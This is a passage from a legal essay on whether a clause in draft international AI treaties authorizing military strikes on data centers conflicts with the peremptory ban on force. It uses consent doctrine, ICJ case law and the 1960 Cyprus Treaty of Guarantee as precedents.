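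These views lead to different results for the treaty but to similar results for the strike:

| View of the peremptory norm | Clause aimed at a member | Clause aimed at an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only aggression is peremptory | Void if it permits aggression without consent; may be valid for lesser force | Void if it permits aggression; may be valid for lesser force |
| The whole ban is peremptory, apart from lawful force (Linderfalk, Johnston, Butchard) | Void unless limited to consent, self-defense or Council authorization | Void unless limited to self-defense or Council authorization |
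| Peremptory status is unproven (Green) | Possibly not void, but the Charter still forbids unconsented force | Possibly not void, but the Charter still forbids the strike |

The entries for parties depend on whether ratifying the treaty counts as consent to a later strike. This issue does not arise for non-parties.

### Why the rest of the treaty falls with the clause

Under Article 44(5) of the Vienna Convention, a court could not strike out an unlawful force clause and keep the rest of the treaty, as national courts often do with one bad term in a contract. The ILC explains that when a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm from the start, the whole treaty is void and nobody may separate the offending provisions. In the AI drafts, the limits on training, the registration of chips and the inspections would all lose their legal force along with Article XII. A severability clause, which is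 meant to preserve the rest of an agreement, would probably not help, since it would be part of the same void treaty.

The words "or a non-Party" in Article XII therefore put much more at risk than the power to strike outsiders. Even if every member validly consented to strikes on its own territory, the treaty would still conflict with the norm because it would let members strike non-parties. The United States and China could then lose the treaty's limits on each other's training runs because of a power that neither intended to use against the other.

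A member that wants to resume training could therefore claim that the treaty was void from the beginning and that it never had any duties under it, instead of giving notice of withdrawal and surrendering its chips. It could do so even if it had knowingly ratified the force clause. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state can lose the right to challenge some defects in a treaty by accepting it, but that article does not apply to conflicts with peremptory norms.

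The law is more forgiving when the norm emerges later. Suppose only aggression is peremptory when states conclude an AI treaty, and they later come to accept that the whole ban is. Under Article 64 the treaty would remain valid until the change. Even then, Article 44(3) would allow the rest to survive if three conditions held:

- the remaining provisions can operate without the force clause
- accepting the clause was not an essential basis of the parties' consent to the treaty
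- continued performance of the rest would not be unjust

An AI treaty could probably meet the first condition, because states can count chips and inspect data centers without using force. The consent condition would be harder to meet. Scher and colleagues call deterrence central to their treaty, and if governments said the same during negotiations, a state that wanted the whole treaty to end could cite those statements. On fairness, the ILC would look at the balance of rights and duties. A state that had given up its chips because it expected force to be used against violators might argue that the remaining treaty was unbalanced.

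The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has taken a strict approach even to peremptory norms that emerged after an agreement was made. In *Aloeboetoe v. Suriname* (1993), it considered an old agreement between the Netherlands and the Saramaka, a community in what is now Suriname. Some of its provisions required the Saramaka to capture escaped slaves and return them to slavery. According to the ILC, the court held that if the agreement was a treaty, it would be void because it contradicted these later norms. The court referred to the agreement as a whole, not only to the provisions on slaves.

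### Who can raise the defect, and what follows

Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, a party that claims a treaty is invalid must follow a set procedure before it stops obeying the treaty. It must notify the other parties in writing, state what it proposes to do, and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If another party objects, they must look for a peaceful solution, for example through negotiation or mediation. If they find none within twelve months, Article 66 lets either side take a dispute about a peremptory norm to the ICJ, unless they agree on arbitration.

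This timetable is too slow for an AI crisis. A member whose data center was two weeks from reaching the training limit could cite special urgency, but a single objection could still keep the case out of court for more than a year.

The United States and China, the two most important countries, might never have to appear before the ICJ under Article 66, because the United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention and China joined with a reservation to that article. The ILC does not regard referral to the court as customary law, so it binds only states that have accepted it. For other states, the ILC recommends a similar but non-binding procedure, under which a state should not act on its claim if the other side offers to go to the ICJ. Members could therefore spend years disagreeing about whether their AI treaty was void.

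A state that never joined the treaty cannot challenge it under Article 65, but it does not need to. If a member bombed its data center, the state could bring a claim for breach of the ban on force, and the treaty would be no defense. Any other state could also invoke the member's responsibility, because the ILC holds that states owe peremptory duties to the international community as a whole.

Article 71 covers what the parties did while they believed the treaty was valid. They must eliminate, as far as possible, the consequences of acts that relied on the offending provision, and bring their relations into line with the peremptory norm. The duty to eliminate consequences, which the ILC treats as one of best efforts, does not extend to acts that relied on harmless provisions. Members that had bombed a data center under Article XII would therefore have to try to undo the effects, perhaps by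 paying to rebuild it. A member that had destroyed its own surplus chips under the treaty could not claim replacements under Article 71, but it could buy new ones, because the treaty's limits would no longer bind it.

If the treaty became void only because of a later norm, Article 71 would release the parties from further performance. Rights and situations already created under the treaty would survive as long as keeping them did not itself conflict with the new norm. A strike that was lawful when it happened would remain lawful, but members could not rely on it to justify another.

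### Whether a court could read the clause down

A court that wanted to keep the limits on AI development would have a strong reason to avoid finding a conflict. It could read the clause down, giving it a narrower meaning that fits the higher rule. The ILC supports this approach, concluding that a treaty that may conflict with a peremptory norm should be interpreted and applied consistently with the norm "as far as possible". This conclusion builds on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, which requires interpreters to take account of other relevant international law.

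The ILC's example is a 2016 judgment on a trade agreement between the European Union and Morocco. Morocco controls much of Western Sahara, and applying the agreement there without regard to the territory's people would have raised a conflict with their right of self-determination. The EU's Court of Justice held that the agreement did not cover the territory, which allowed the rest of the agreement to stand. Owen also left room for a narrower reading in his 1979 memo, where he said the Soviet–Afghan treaty would be void only if it actually supported the intervention.

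Article XII gives some basis for the same reading. Its opening paragraph relies on Article 51 of the Charter, it requires necessity and proportionality, and it mentions an appeal to the Security Council. A court could conclude that members meant to list the kinds of action they might take when the Charter already allowed them to use force. "Military action to disable or destroy AI hardware" would then mean only military action in response to an armed attack, with the Council's authorization, or with the host state's valid consent.

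The rest of the article makes this difficult, because it expressly covers non-parties and lets a member act without an armed attack or the Council's approval. Scher and colleagues emphasize deterrence, which suggests that this was deliberate. The ILC warns interpreters not to give a rule a meaning that the normal methods of interpretation do not support. If they cannot reconcile the text with the norm, the text is void. The trade agreement was easier to save because it did not mention Western Sahara, whereas Article XII expressly mentions non-parties, which a court would have to exclude.

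Shorter clauses leave a court more room for interpretation. If a treaty let its members "take action" to restore compliance, a court could easily read that as allowing only peaceful measures. Whether to read those words that way was central to the dispute over the 1960 treaty on Cyprus. The AI drafts would be harder to interpret this way, but a court might still try, because otherwise every limit on training and chips would be lost. Even if it succeeded, members would have no more right to use force than they had before signing.

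## Checking whether a party's advance consent still holds when it objects

Outside self-defense and Security Council action, a strike on a treaty member can be lawful only if that member has consented to it. A government that agrees to an operation and then cooperates raises few problems. But a member is most likely to face a strike when it is defying the treaty, and it will then almost certainly object.

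### What makes consent valid

Under Article 20 of the ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility, if a state validly consents to a "given act" by another state, the act does not wrong the consenting state as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. The state that relies on the consent must prove it.

Whoever consents must have authority to speak for the state on that subject. The ILC cites Belgium's dispatch of troops to Congo in 1960, when governments disputed whether a regional authority could consent or only the central government could. *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law* (Hafner 2009), a report for a society of international lawyers, cites Georg Nolte's conclusion that only a state's highest organs can validly consent to foreign military action. A properly ratified treaty would normally meet this test.

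Consent must also be free of error, fraud, corruption and coercion. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Austria had not consented to its annexation by Germany in 1938, and that any consent would have been coerced. Similarly, Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it was procured by an unlawful threat or use of force. This could be a problem for the AI drafts, because Article XII also covers countries that have not joined. A small country that ratified because members had threatened to bomb its data centers could argue that its consent was never valid.

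The state must actually have expressed its consent, and others may not presume it just because the state would have agreed if asked. Conduct can sometimes express consent. In the Savarkar arbitration of 1911, the tribunal held that France had implicitly consented to a British arrest on French soil because a French gendarme had helped to make it. For military action, however, Hafner requires explicit consent that leaves no doubt, because such action is so intrusive.

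Finally, the act must stay within what the state consented to. The ILC explains that consent to commercial overflights does not cover planes carrying troops, and consent to a one-year deployment does not cover a second year. Breaking a side condition is less serious. A visiting army that fails to pay its rent commits a wrong but does not become an occupying force. Under Article XII, publishing the required statement a few days late might be a minor wrong like this, but bombing a site before trying the milder measures the article requires would more likely fall outside the consent altogether.

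### Whether consent removes the breach or excuses it

Article 26 of the ILC's articles rules out excuses, including consent, for breaching a peremptory norm. Its commentary says that one state cannot release another from such a norm "by treaty or otherwise". But the same paragraph says that consent may be relevant in applying some peremptory norms, for example when a state agrees to a foreign military presence for a lawful purpose.

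In a 1999 report that Butchard quotes, James Crawford, who oversaw the completion of the articles, had suggested how to reconcile these statements. He wrote that some peremptory norms contain an "intrinsic" element of consent. For example, the ban on force does not apply in certain cases where a state has agreed to force on its territory, so there is no breach to excuse. But two states cannot agree that the ban will no longer apply between them. Crawford did not explain how to tell a valid permission from an invalid waiver of the whole rule, and a force clause could plausibly be either.

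Hafner also rejects the idea that consent excuses a breach, partly because Article 26 would defeat the excuse. Hafner prefers to say that international law permits, or at least does not prohibit, military assistance to a consenting state. Specialists still debate the issue. Federica Paddeu, for example, has analyzed consent as a defense to the ban on force in work for the International Law Association (ILA).

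The disagreement affects when consent has to exist. If the ban covers only force that the territorial state has not agreed to, the state must consent at the time force is used. An old treaty may be evidence of that consent, but the government's public objection is strong evidence against it. If consent merely excuses a breach of the ban, Article 26 seems to rule it out, whenever it was given. A state that relies on a treaty therefore needs Crawford's account to be right, and must also show that a ratification from years ago still counts as present consent.

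### Consent to one operation and consent in a treaty

A government that invites foreign troops for a particular operation usually knows the target, the forces involved and the reason for acting. Lawyers call this ad hoc consent. Governments can instead use a treaty to give standing consent to future operations, before anyone knows which country will be the target or what its government will have done. Such arrangements are not rare. Hafner, drawing on the American scholar David Wippman, lists fourteen places where treaty-based intervention has arisen, from Bosnia to Sikkim.

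A treaty can combine advance consent with consent given at the time. Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges members to help a fellow member after a terrorist attack or disaster, but only if that member's political authorities request it. The affected government gives its permission by making that request. Article XII of the AI drafts does not require this later permission.

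According to Hafner, standing consent in a treaty can make foreign military action lawful only if the treaty clearly specifies the conditions for the action and its character. Hafner thinks the 1977 Panama Canal treaties, which let the United States defend the canal, probably meet this standard. A general right to intervene does not meet it, so the acting state would need fresh consent each time.

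### Three views of a later objection

Lieblich (2014) examines consent to intervention in civil wars under both the law of international agreements and the law on the use of force. A treaty clause authorizing force should also be examined under both. A government can still be bound by its promise under treaty law but no longer consent under the ban on force. Much of the disagreement among scholars is about whether the binding promise or the lack of current consent determines if a strike is lawful.

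**Treaty consent binds despite the objection.** The main argument for this view is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it binds itself. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ, held in the *Wimbledon* case in 1923 that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by accepting a treaty obligation. Every treaty restricts what later governments may do. A force clause would also deter little if a violator could cancel it by objecting, since violators are the members most likely to object.

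Harrell, whose work Hafner discusses, concludes that an earlier treaty can prevail over a government's present wishes. But Harrell accepts that peremptory norms limit this power, and writes mainly about regional organizations such as the African Union, where several governments must usually agree before anyone acts. Harrell regards this requirement as a check on abuse, but Article XII lacks it because any single member may decide to strike. In their reply to Hafner's questionnaire, Michael Reisman and Mahnoush Arsanjani take the more moderate position that the right to revoke consent depends on the treaty's terms.

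Supporters of binding consent can also point to the UN Charter. By joining the UN, states accept that the Security Council may authorize force against them, and they cannot cancel that power by objecting later. If all standing consent to force were invalid, it would be hard to explain why the Council's powers are lawful. Butchard faults other scholars for failing to explain this. His own explanation is that Article 2(4) bans only unilateral force. If he is correct, the Charter is a poor precedent for an AI treaty that lets individual members attack without the Council's authorization.

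Hafner argues that treaty consent lapses when the government objects, and finds that state practice and most scholarship seem to support this view. The argument is that foreign force intrudes so deeply on a state's control of its territory that the state must be able to change its mind, even if the treaty is specific enough to make a fresh request unnecessary. Hafner names Wippman as a strong supporter of this view.

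Hafner also argues that even if a government breaches the treaty by objecting to strikes it had promised to tolerate, bombing it would still be force against an unwilling state. The other members could demand compensation or take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make a state comply again, but countermeasures may not include force. This is probably the best argument on either side, because Hafner accepts that treaties bind and denies only that the other members may treat a state that broke its promise as if it had kept it.

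Hafner also argues, less convincingly, that a state may revoke its consent because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes keeping troops in a country after the agreement that allowed them there has ended. But a treaty that requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal does not end when a member objects, so the definition does not show that an objection alone is enough to revoke consent.

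Hafner then served as rapporteur for the Institut de droit international's 2011 resolution *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, which deals with military assistance on request. Article 4 requires an ad hoc request for the specific case, even where a treaty provides for assistance. Under Article 5, a state may withdraw its consent at any time, whether or not it gave that consent in a treaty.

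The resolution is not binding, and it covers only help for a government against non-state actors, such as rioters or terrorists, in situations short of civil war. Bombing a data center that the government itself runs is far outside that scope. A state's right to send away its helpers may not imply a right to refuse an attack. A defender of Article XII could argue that assistance is for the government's benefit and so ends when the government no longer wants it, while a force clause exists to restrain the government. The resolution is therefore good evidence of how specialists think about treaty consent, but it does not settle whether advance consent to force still holds when the party objects.

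**The consent is invalid from the start.** Giorgio Gaja, another of the ILC's special rapporteurs, wrote in 2006 that a state may validly consent to a specific intervention, but that a general consent letting another state intervene "on its own initiative" conflicts with the peremptory norm. On this view, the target's later objection makes no difference, because the consent was already invalid for leaving the decision to intervene to another state.

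Butchard quotes the Belgian scholar Olivier Corten, who draws a similar distinction. In Corten's view, a treaty is enough to allow foreign troops to be present in a country or pass through it, and the state can end that permission under the ordinary rules of treaty law. But if the troops are going to use force, Corten thinks only ad hoc consent will do. Butchard broadly agrees, because under a vague standing consent the target has no say in the decision to use force, which makes the force unilateral and inconsistent with the UN's purposes. But Butchard would accept "ad hoc or informed" consent. That may leave room for a treaty so precise that each member knows exactly what it is agreeing to, although it is unclear how precise the treaty would have to be.

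Erika de Wet, a specialist in military assistance on request, argues that even with a government's current consent, force violates the ban on force if it stops a people from determining its political future. Butchard thinks this confuses the state's independence with its people's rights, but he reaches a similar result by relying on the UN's purposes. A strike that only destroys chips would rarely raise this problem, but a long occupation to keep a country's data centers closed might.

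### What the ICJ decided about Ugandan troops in Congo

The leading judgment on withdrawn consent is the ICJ's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). The Democratic Republic of the Congo had allowed Ugandan troops into its eastern border area to act against rebels. In April 1998 the two governments signed a protocol on security along their common border. That July, Congo's president, Laurent-Désiré Kabila, announced the end of the foreign military presence, but he named only Rwandan forces. The Ugandan troops stayed, and in August they began to advance much deeper into the country.

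Uganda argued that Kabila's statement was about Rwanda and that Congo could end its consent only by formally denouncing the protocol. The ICJ agreed that the statement was ambiguous but held that Congo could withdraw consent without any particular formalities. It found that any consent had ended at the latest by 8 August 1998, the close of a regional summit at Victoria Falls where Congo accused Uganda and Rwanda of invading it. The court also found that Congo's consent had never been open-ended. It covered only action against rebels near the border, so Uganda's advance would have exceeded it even if Congo had not withdrawn it.

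The judgment shows how easily a government can revoke an ordinary invitation. It is less helpful on treaties, because the court did not treat the protocol as the source of Uganda's permission. Congo had let the troops in before signing the protocol, so it could withdraw that consent without ending a treaty. A state relying on Article XII would argue that its permission comes from the treaty itself and is harder to revoke.

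Another part of the judgment is more damaging to the AI drafts. In 1999 the warring governments signed a ceasefire agreement at Lusaka that set a timetable for foreign troops to leave. Uganda claimed that Congo, by signing, had consented to the troops staying until then. The court held that Congo had accepted a practical plan for ending the war but had not made the Ugandan presence lawful. Paragraph 8 of Article XII may have a similar weakness, because a promise not to answer a strike with force concerns the target's own behavior, and a court might hesitate to read it as consent to the strike.

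### Which view has the most support

Most of the specialists who answered Hafner's questionnaire thought that a state could withdraw consent at any time. Reisman and Arsanjani thought it depended on the treaty's terms, and Budislav Vukas thought it depended on whether a new situation had arisen. The majority's answers and the Institut's resolution make the view that consent lapses once the state objects the best supported of the three. Gaja and Corten go further, but they agree that a strike over the target's objection is unlawful.

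That support comes mainly from scholars, many of whom worked on the same project, and no court has squarely decided the point. The International Law Association's 2022 interim report describes consent as an uncontested legal basis for military operations, but notes that withdrawing it raises important questions. A final report, planned under a mandate that runs to 2026, was meant to cover consent given by treaty. The interim report already lists keeping troops in a state after it withdraws consent as a possible breach of the ban on force, even if nobody fires a shot. Governments' reactions to actual claims of a treaty right, above all in Cyprus, carry more weight than any of these reports.

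### Test case 1: the member that objects

In test case 1, a member government that ratified Article XII objects to a strike on its data center, which is two weeks from exceeding the general training limit.

Even if treaty consent binds a party despite its objection, the attacker has to rely on Article XII, which at most implies that consent. A court that applied Hafner's requirement of clear conditions could easily find the article too vague, because it lets the attacker judge both the evidence and the urgency.

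The attacker would also have to meet the article's conditions, and it probably could not do so yet. Two weeks leaves time for the complaint and inspection procedure, so a strike now would not be a last resort. The run has not yet exceeded the limit, so the attacker would need evidence that the run is aimed at superintelligence and could not rely on the presumption. On the view most favorable to the attacker, a strike would therefore be lawful only if the court accepts Article XII as consent, and then only after the procedure has failed or a real emergency has made it useless.

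If consent lapses when the government objects, the strike is unlawful. The government does not have to leave the treaty or wait out the twelve months' notice first, because it is withdrawing only its consent to the strike. It remains bound by the training limits and is still violating them, so the other members can respond with the sanctions and closer monitoring that the treaty provides.

If the consent was invalid from the start, the strike would be unlawful even if the government had kept silent. The consequences for the treaty would also be much worse, because the training limits would become invalid along with the clause. A court that considered consent revocable could instead try to save Article XII by reading it as a permission that each member may withdraw. That reading is difficult because the article requires members to tolerate strikes and mentions no right to refuse them.

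The best-supported answer in test case 1 is that the attacker may not lawfully bomb the objecting government on the basis of that government's ratification. The result would change if that government fell and its successor asked for the strike, because the attacker would then have the actual government's consent to a specific operation and would not need Article XII.

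## What the Cyprus Treaty of Guarantee shows

The closest precedent for test case 1 is Turkey's landing in Cyprus on 20 July 1974. Turkey sent troops into the territory of another treaty party without that party's consent, relying on a clause in the Treaty of Guarantee, which Cyprus had signed in 1960. Since 1963, governments have disagreed about what that clause allows.

### The 1960 settlement

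In the 1950s Cyprus was a British colony. Greek Cypriots made up about four-fifths of the population, and many wanted union with Greece, while the Turkish Cypriot minority pressed for partition. *Opinion of Professor M.H. Mendelson*, a 1997 legal opinion on Cyprus's application to join the European Union, describes the compromise that followed. In February 1959 Greece and Turkey agreed in Zurich on an independent state, and Britain and the leaders of both communities accepted the plan in London the same month. The constitution provided for a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice president, each with a veto over most foreign affairs, defense and security decisions. It also ruled out any amendment of its core provisions, the Basic Articles.

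Cyprus, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom signed the Treaty of Guarantee on 16 August 1960, the day Cyprus became independent. The text is in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1960). In Article I, Cyprus promises to maintain its independence and respect its constitution, and bans activity likely to promote partition or union with another state. In Article II, the other three states guarantee Cyprus's independence and constitutional order, and promise to prohibit, as far as it concerns them, any activity aimed at union or partition.

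Under Article IV, if the treaty is breached, the three guarantors "undertake to consult together" about the "representations or measures" needed to make the parties observe it. If joint action proves impossible, each guarantor keeps a right "to take action with the sole aim" of restoring the order the treaty created. The treaty does not mention troops or force, and it does not specify who decides that joint action is impossible.

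### The first crisis, 1963–65

The constitution broke down after just over three years. In December 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed thirteen amendments, some of which would have changed Basic Articles. Turkey and the Turkish Cypriots rejected them, and fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots began days later. On 25 December Turkish jets flew over the island. Makarios apparently announced on 1 January that he was abrogating the treaty, but after talks with British representatives he said only that Cyprus would seek to end it "by appropriate means".

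Cyprus took the threat of invasion to the UN. On 18 February 1964, the Soviet delegate warned the Security Council of a growing danger that Turkey would invade (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1964). Cyprus's foreign minister, Spyros Kyprianou, told the Council in the mid-1960s that the 1960 agreements were unequal treaties imposed on Cyprus and therefore void. But Kareklas (2022), in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, notes that Cyprus never fully pursued this argument. Cyprus's British adviser, Elihu Lauterpacht, had told the government in January 1964 that the treaty was valid but gave no right of armed intervention.

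In Resolution 186 of March 1964, the UN Security Council (1964) noted the parties' positions on the 1960 treaties and quoted Article 2(4) of the Charter in full. It then called on all UN members to refrain from any action or threat likely to worsen the situation in "the sovereign Republic of Cyprus". Quoting Article 2(4) favored Cyprus, since the Council would have had little reason to repeat the ban on force if it accepted a treaty right to invade. But the Council did not say how Article 2(4) affected Article IV, so each side could still claim that its reading was consistent with the Charter.

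In June 1964 the United States used the treaty's conditions to oppose a Turkish invasion. President Lyndon Johnson wrote to Turkey's prime minister, İsmet İnönü, that the treaty required the guarantors to consult each other and excluded partition, which Johnson understood to be the purpose of the planned landing. Neither point depended on whether "action" included force. Turkey did not invade that year, although its aircraft attacked Greek Cypriot positions in August.

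In December 1965 the UN General Assembly came closer to rejecting Turkey's claim. In Resolution 2077 it recognized that Cyprus should enjoy full independence without foreign intervention, and it called on states not to intervene there. Cyprus could cite this as the Assembly's view of Article IV. But only 47 states voted for the resolution. Five voted against it, including Turkey and the United States, and 54 abstained. Such resolutions are not binding, and this vote was too divided to show that states generally rejected a treaty right to intervene.

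### The coup and the two advances, 1974

On 15 July 1974 the Cypriot National Guard, acting on instructions from the military junta in Athens, overthrew Makarios and installed Nicos Sampson, who had fought for union with Greece. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London two days later to propose joint action under the treaty, but Britain declined. Turkish forces landed on 20 July, and Ecevit announced that Turkey, as a guarantor, was fulfilling its "legal responsibility".

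The Security Council met the same day. Cyprus's representative argued that the landing breached both the treaty and the Charter, because Article IV allowed only peaceful measures. Turkey replied that the treaty gave it the right to take military action to restore constitutional government and protect the Turkish Cypriots. The Council then adopted Resolution 353, which supporters of both positions have cited since. It demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention that violated Cyprus's sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity. It also asked foreign troops to leave, except those present under international agreements.

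Turkey could argue that its troops were there under the Treaty of Guarantee. The exception more naturally refers to the small Greek and Turkish contingents that a separate 1960 treaty allowed on the island, but the Council did not say so explicitly. Kareklas considers the landing illegal and thinks the UN's resolutions show this, but acknowledges that they do not expressly condemn it.

Within three days of the landing, both the Athens junta and Sampson's regime had fallen. Glafkos Clerides, the president of Cyprus's House of Representatives, became acting president under the 1960 constitution. The guarantors met in Geneva and agreed on 30 July to stop expanding the territory they held. Turkey then controlled about 5% of the island, according to *Cyprus and the Rule of Law*, a 1991 article by Rossides, an American lawyer strongly critical of Turkey. On 13 August Turkey gave Greece and Britain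 36 hours to accept autonomous Turkish Cypriot areas covering 34% of Cyprus. Turkish forces advanced again the next day and took more than 37%. Rossides writes that they expelled over 180,000 Greek Cypriots from their homes.

Other governments and institutions reacted more sharply to the second advance. According to Kareklas, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had described the first landing as the exercise of a treaty right, but European states did not maintain that view after the second. The United States said on 13 August that further military action would be unjustified because diplomacy had not been exhausted. In Resolution 360, the Security Council recorded its "formal disapproval of the unilateral military actions undertaken" against Cyprus. These reactions are poor evidence of a general rule about treaty-based force because most of them concerned how Turkey used the claimed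 right rather than whether it existed.

### What "action" means

Turkey's best textual argument is that the right to "take action", which Article IV reserves for when consultation has failed, ought to cover more than protest or negotiation, because a guarantor needs no special right to do those. Article 42 of the UN Charter also uses "action" for the Security Council's military operations by air, sea or land forces. In English the word can plainly include an invasion, and the equally authentic French text, *le droit d'agir* (the right to act), is no narrower.

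A right to take only peaceful action could still add something, because without the treaty, a guarantor that put economic pressure on Cyprus to restore its vice president's veto might be interfering in its internal affairs. Other states have been more explicit when they wanted a right to use troops. In a 1954 agreement, for example, Egypt allowed British military forces to return to the Suez Canal area if certain states came under attack. The ordinary meaning of "action" therefore permits Turkey's reading but does not require it.

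The negotiating record is thin because the Zurich participants kept no official minutes. The main account comes from the historian Stephen Xydis, who interviewed the Greek negotiators. As Kareklas retells it, Turkey asked for an express reference to "military" action. Greece objected that the Charter prohibited such action, except perhaps under a Security Council decision. The two sides then settled on the present text, though the Turks still considered force an option of last resort and the Greeks did not.

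If this account is accurate, a court might infer that Turkey had asked for military action and failed to get it. But the account also suggests that the negotiators never agreed to exclude force and chose a word that each government could defend at home. Because the account comes from one side's recollections, a court would probably give it limited weight.

The strongest argument for the narrow reading is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the use of force. The guarantors were already UN members when they signed the treaty, and Cyprus joined the following month. A court could therefore interpret the ambiguous word "action" narrowly, so that the treaty complies with the ban. Lauterpacht's 1964 advice fits this approach, since he upheld the treaty but denied that it authorized an invasion.

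Britain did not officially adopt either reading. When asked in Parliament whether Britain had been entitled to use force, its foreign secretary, James Callaghan, answered, "I dare say legally we had." In 1976, a House of Commons committee concluded that Britain had a legal right and a moral obligation to intervene. Hugh Foot, who had signed the treaty for Britain, later told the House of Lords he was ashamed that his country had failed to carry out its undertaking. But only Turkey openly based an invasion on the clause.

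I think the narrow reading is legally stronger, mainly because of Article 2(4), but the text is ambiguous enough that a careful government lawyer could have advised otherwise in 1974.

### Whether the clause was void or overridden

If "action" does include force, the clause may be void because it conflicts with the peremptory ban on force, or the Charter may override it. Kareklas makes both arguments. Mendelson's opinion replies in detail to the first argument, and the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes that part on its website.

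Mendelson concedes that the ban on force is now peremptory, but points out that the Vienna Convention is not retroactive and that before 1969 lawyers disputed whether peremptory norms existed. A clause from 1960 was therefore not necessarily void from the start. If a later norm invalidated Article IV, the rest of the treaty could probably survive. Mendelson adds that no party had used the Convention's formal procedure for challenging a treaty, and that all three guarantors and the Security Council still treated the 1960 agreements as valid.

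These points support the validity of the treaty more than the legality of Turkey's landing. Mendelson was writing about EU membership and needed only Articles I and II to remain valid. The important date for the use of force is 1974, when Turkey landed troops, and by then the International Law Commission had described the ban on force as peremptory. The Charter's ban also bound all three guarantors in 1960, whether or not it was peremptory, so Turkey still needed valid consent or another lawful ground for force.

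The parties' continued reliance on the treaty also does not show that they accepted a right to invade. Before the European Commission of Human Rights, Cyprus argued that Turkey's intervention had violated the Treaty of Guarantee. Cyprus was therefore assuming that the treaty was valid while denying that it permitted the intervention.

Kareklas also reports a possible exception for Cyprus. The German lawyer Wilhelm Wengler thought that a treaty right to intervene against the will of a future government generally breached a peremptory norm, but that it might be valid if it protected an agreement between different peoples to live in one state. The Italian scholar Natalino Ronzitti thought this fitted Cyprus perfectly. Even if they are right, the exception would not cover an AI treaty, which does not protect an agreement of that kind.

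### Whether Turkey stayed within the clause

Turkey's conduct could breach Article IV even if the clause allowed force. The two advances look quite different when measured against its conditions:

| Condition | Landing of 20 July | Advance of 14 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A breach of the treaty | The coup overthrew the constitutional government | Sampson had gone, but the 1960 power-sharing system was still not working |
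| Consultation among the guarantors | Turkey consulted Britain but had only indirect contact with Greece | All three met in Geneva, until Turkey issued its ultimatum |
| Joint action not possible | Britain had declined to act | Talks were still under way |
| Sole aim of restoring the 1960 order | Disputed | Very hard to defend, since the result was partition |

Kareklas argues that Turkey failed to consult properly even in July, because an American envoy's mediation between Ankara and Athens was no substitute for talks among the guarantors. Article IV makes no exception for a guarantor responsible for the breach, which weakens any Turkish reply that consulting the junta behind the coup would have been pointless.

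The purpose of the first landing is also uncertain. Ecevit declined to say whether Turkey meant to restore Makarios or would withdraw its troops afterward. A Turkish communiqué gave the safety of the Turkish Cypriots as a reason for the landing, an aim that overlaps with restoring the 1960 order but differs from it.

Clerides's appointment restored the government that existed before the coup, but Turkish Cypriots had been outside that government since the breakdown of 1963–64. Rossides's argument that the appointment had already restored the constitutional position by the time of the second advance is therefore only partly true. The Geneva declaration also called for the vice president to resume his functions. Turkey thus had a reasonable argument that the 1960 order had still not been restored in August.

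However, Turkey could not reasonably claim that dividing the island would restore that order, because Article II obliged it to oppose partition. Turkish Cypriot leaders proclaimed a separate state in 1983, which only Turkey recognizes, and the Security Council called the proclamation incompatible with the Treaty of Guarantee. The second advance therefore seems unlawful even under Turkey's reading of "action".

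### Why nobody settled the dispute

The Treaty of Guarantee has no clause on settling disputes, but the companion Treaty of Establishment, which deals largely with Britain's military bases, does. If negotiations fail, a dispute goes to a tribunal with one member from each of the four states and an independent chair nominated by the ICJ's president. This procedure covers only disputes about "this Treaty", meaning the Treaty of Establishment, so it probably did not apply to Article IV of the Treaty of Guarantee, although Kareklas argues that Turkey should have used it before invading.

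The ICJ could not take the case without the consent of the states involved. The Security Council could have stated a view on Article IV, but it first wanted to stop the fighting, which was easier with wording that both sides could accept. In Geneva, the guarantors also signed a statement that their agreement did not prejudice their respective views of the treaty.

The parties also had reasons not to press the point. Britain's bases depend on the same group of agreements, and a House of Commons committee warned in 1987 that the "whole edifice" might collapse if Britain abandoned the guarantee. Cyprus relied on the treaty's ban on partition.

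### The guarantee in current talks

The treaty remains in force, and the right to intervene is still one of the main obstacles to reunification. In 2017 the two communities' leaders and the three guarantors met in Crans-Montana, Switzerland. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed ending the unilateral right of intervention and replacing the guarantee with a new security system. Greece and the Greek Cypriots wanted to end the right and have Turkish troops leave, but Turkey was unwilling to give up both at once. The talks collapsed that July.

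Guterres reconvened the same parties for informal meetings in 2025. In July 2026 the Turkish Cypriot foreign minister, Tahsin Ertuğruloğlu, said that neither Turkey nor the Turkish Cypriots would accept a deal requiring them to give up the guarantor rights, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Cyprus vows to preserve Türkiye's guarantor role*. Guterres visited the island later that month and announced that another enlarged meeting would follow further preparation. In late September the Turkish Cypriot leader, Tufan Erhurman, was still asking for a meeting where success was guaranteed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Erhurman calls for enlarged meeting ‘where success is guaranteed’* (2026).

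Turkey also invokes its status as a guarantor in disputes that have little to do with Article IV. When France and Cyprus signed an agreement in 2026 on stationing forces, Turkey's defense ministry objected that France was not a guarantor, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense Ministry warns over France-Greek Cyprus military deal*. But the Treaty of Guarantee does not restrict the stationing of troops in Cyprus to guarantors.

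### What a drafter of an AI treaty can take from Cyprus

The ambiguity of the word "action" helped Greece and Turkey reach agreement in 1959, but when the coup came they disagreed about whether it included force. The AI drafts avoid this ambiguity by expressly naming military action. That clarity has a legal drawback. Cyprus has been able to deny that Article IV permits force while defending the rest of its treaty. A member of the AI treaty would find it much harder to deny that Article XII permits force, and might have to argue that the whole treaty was void.

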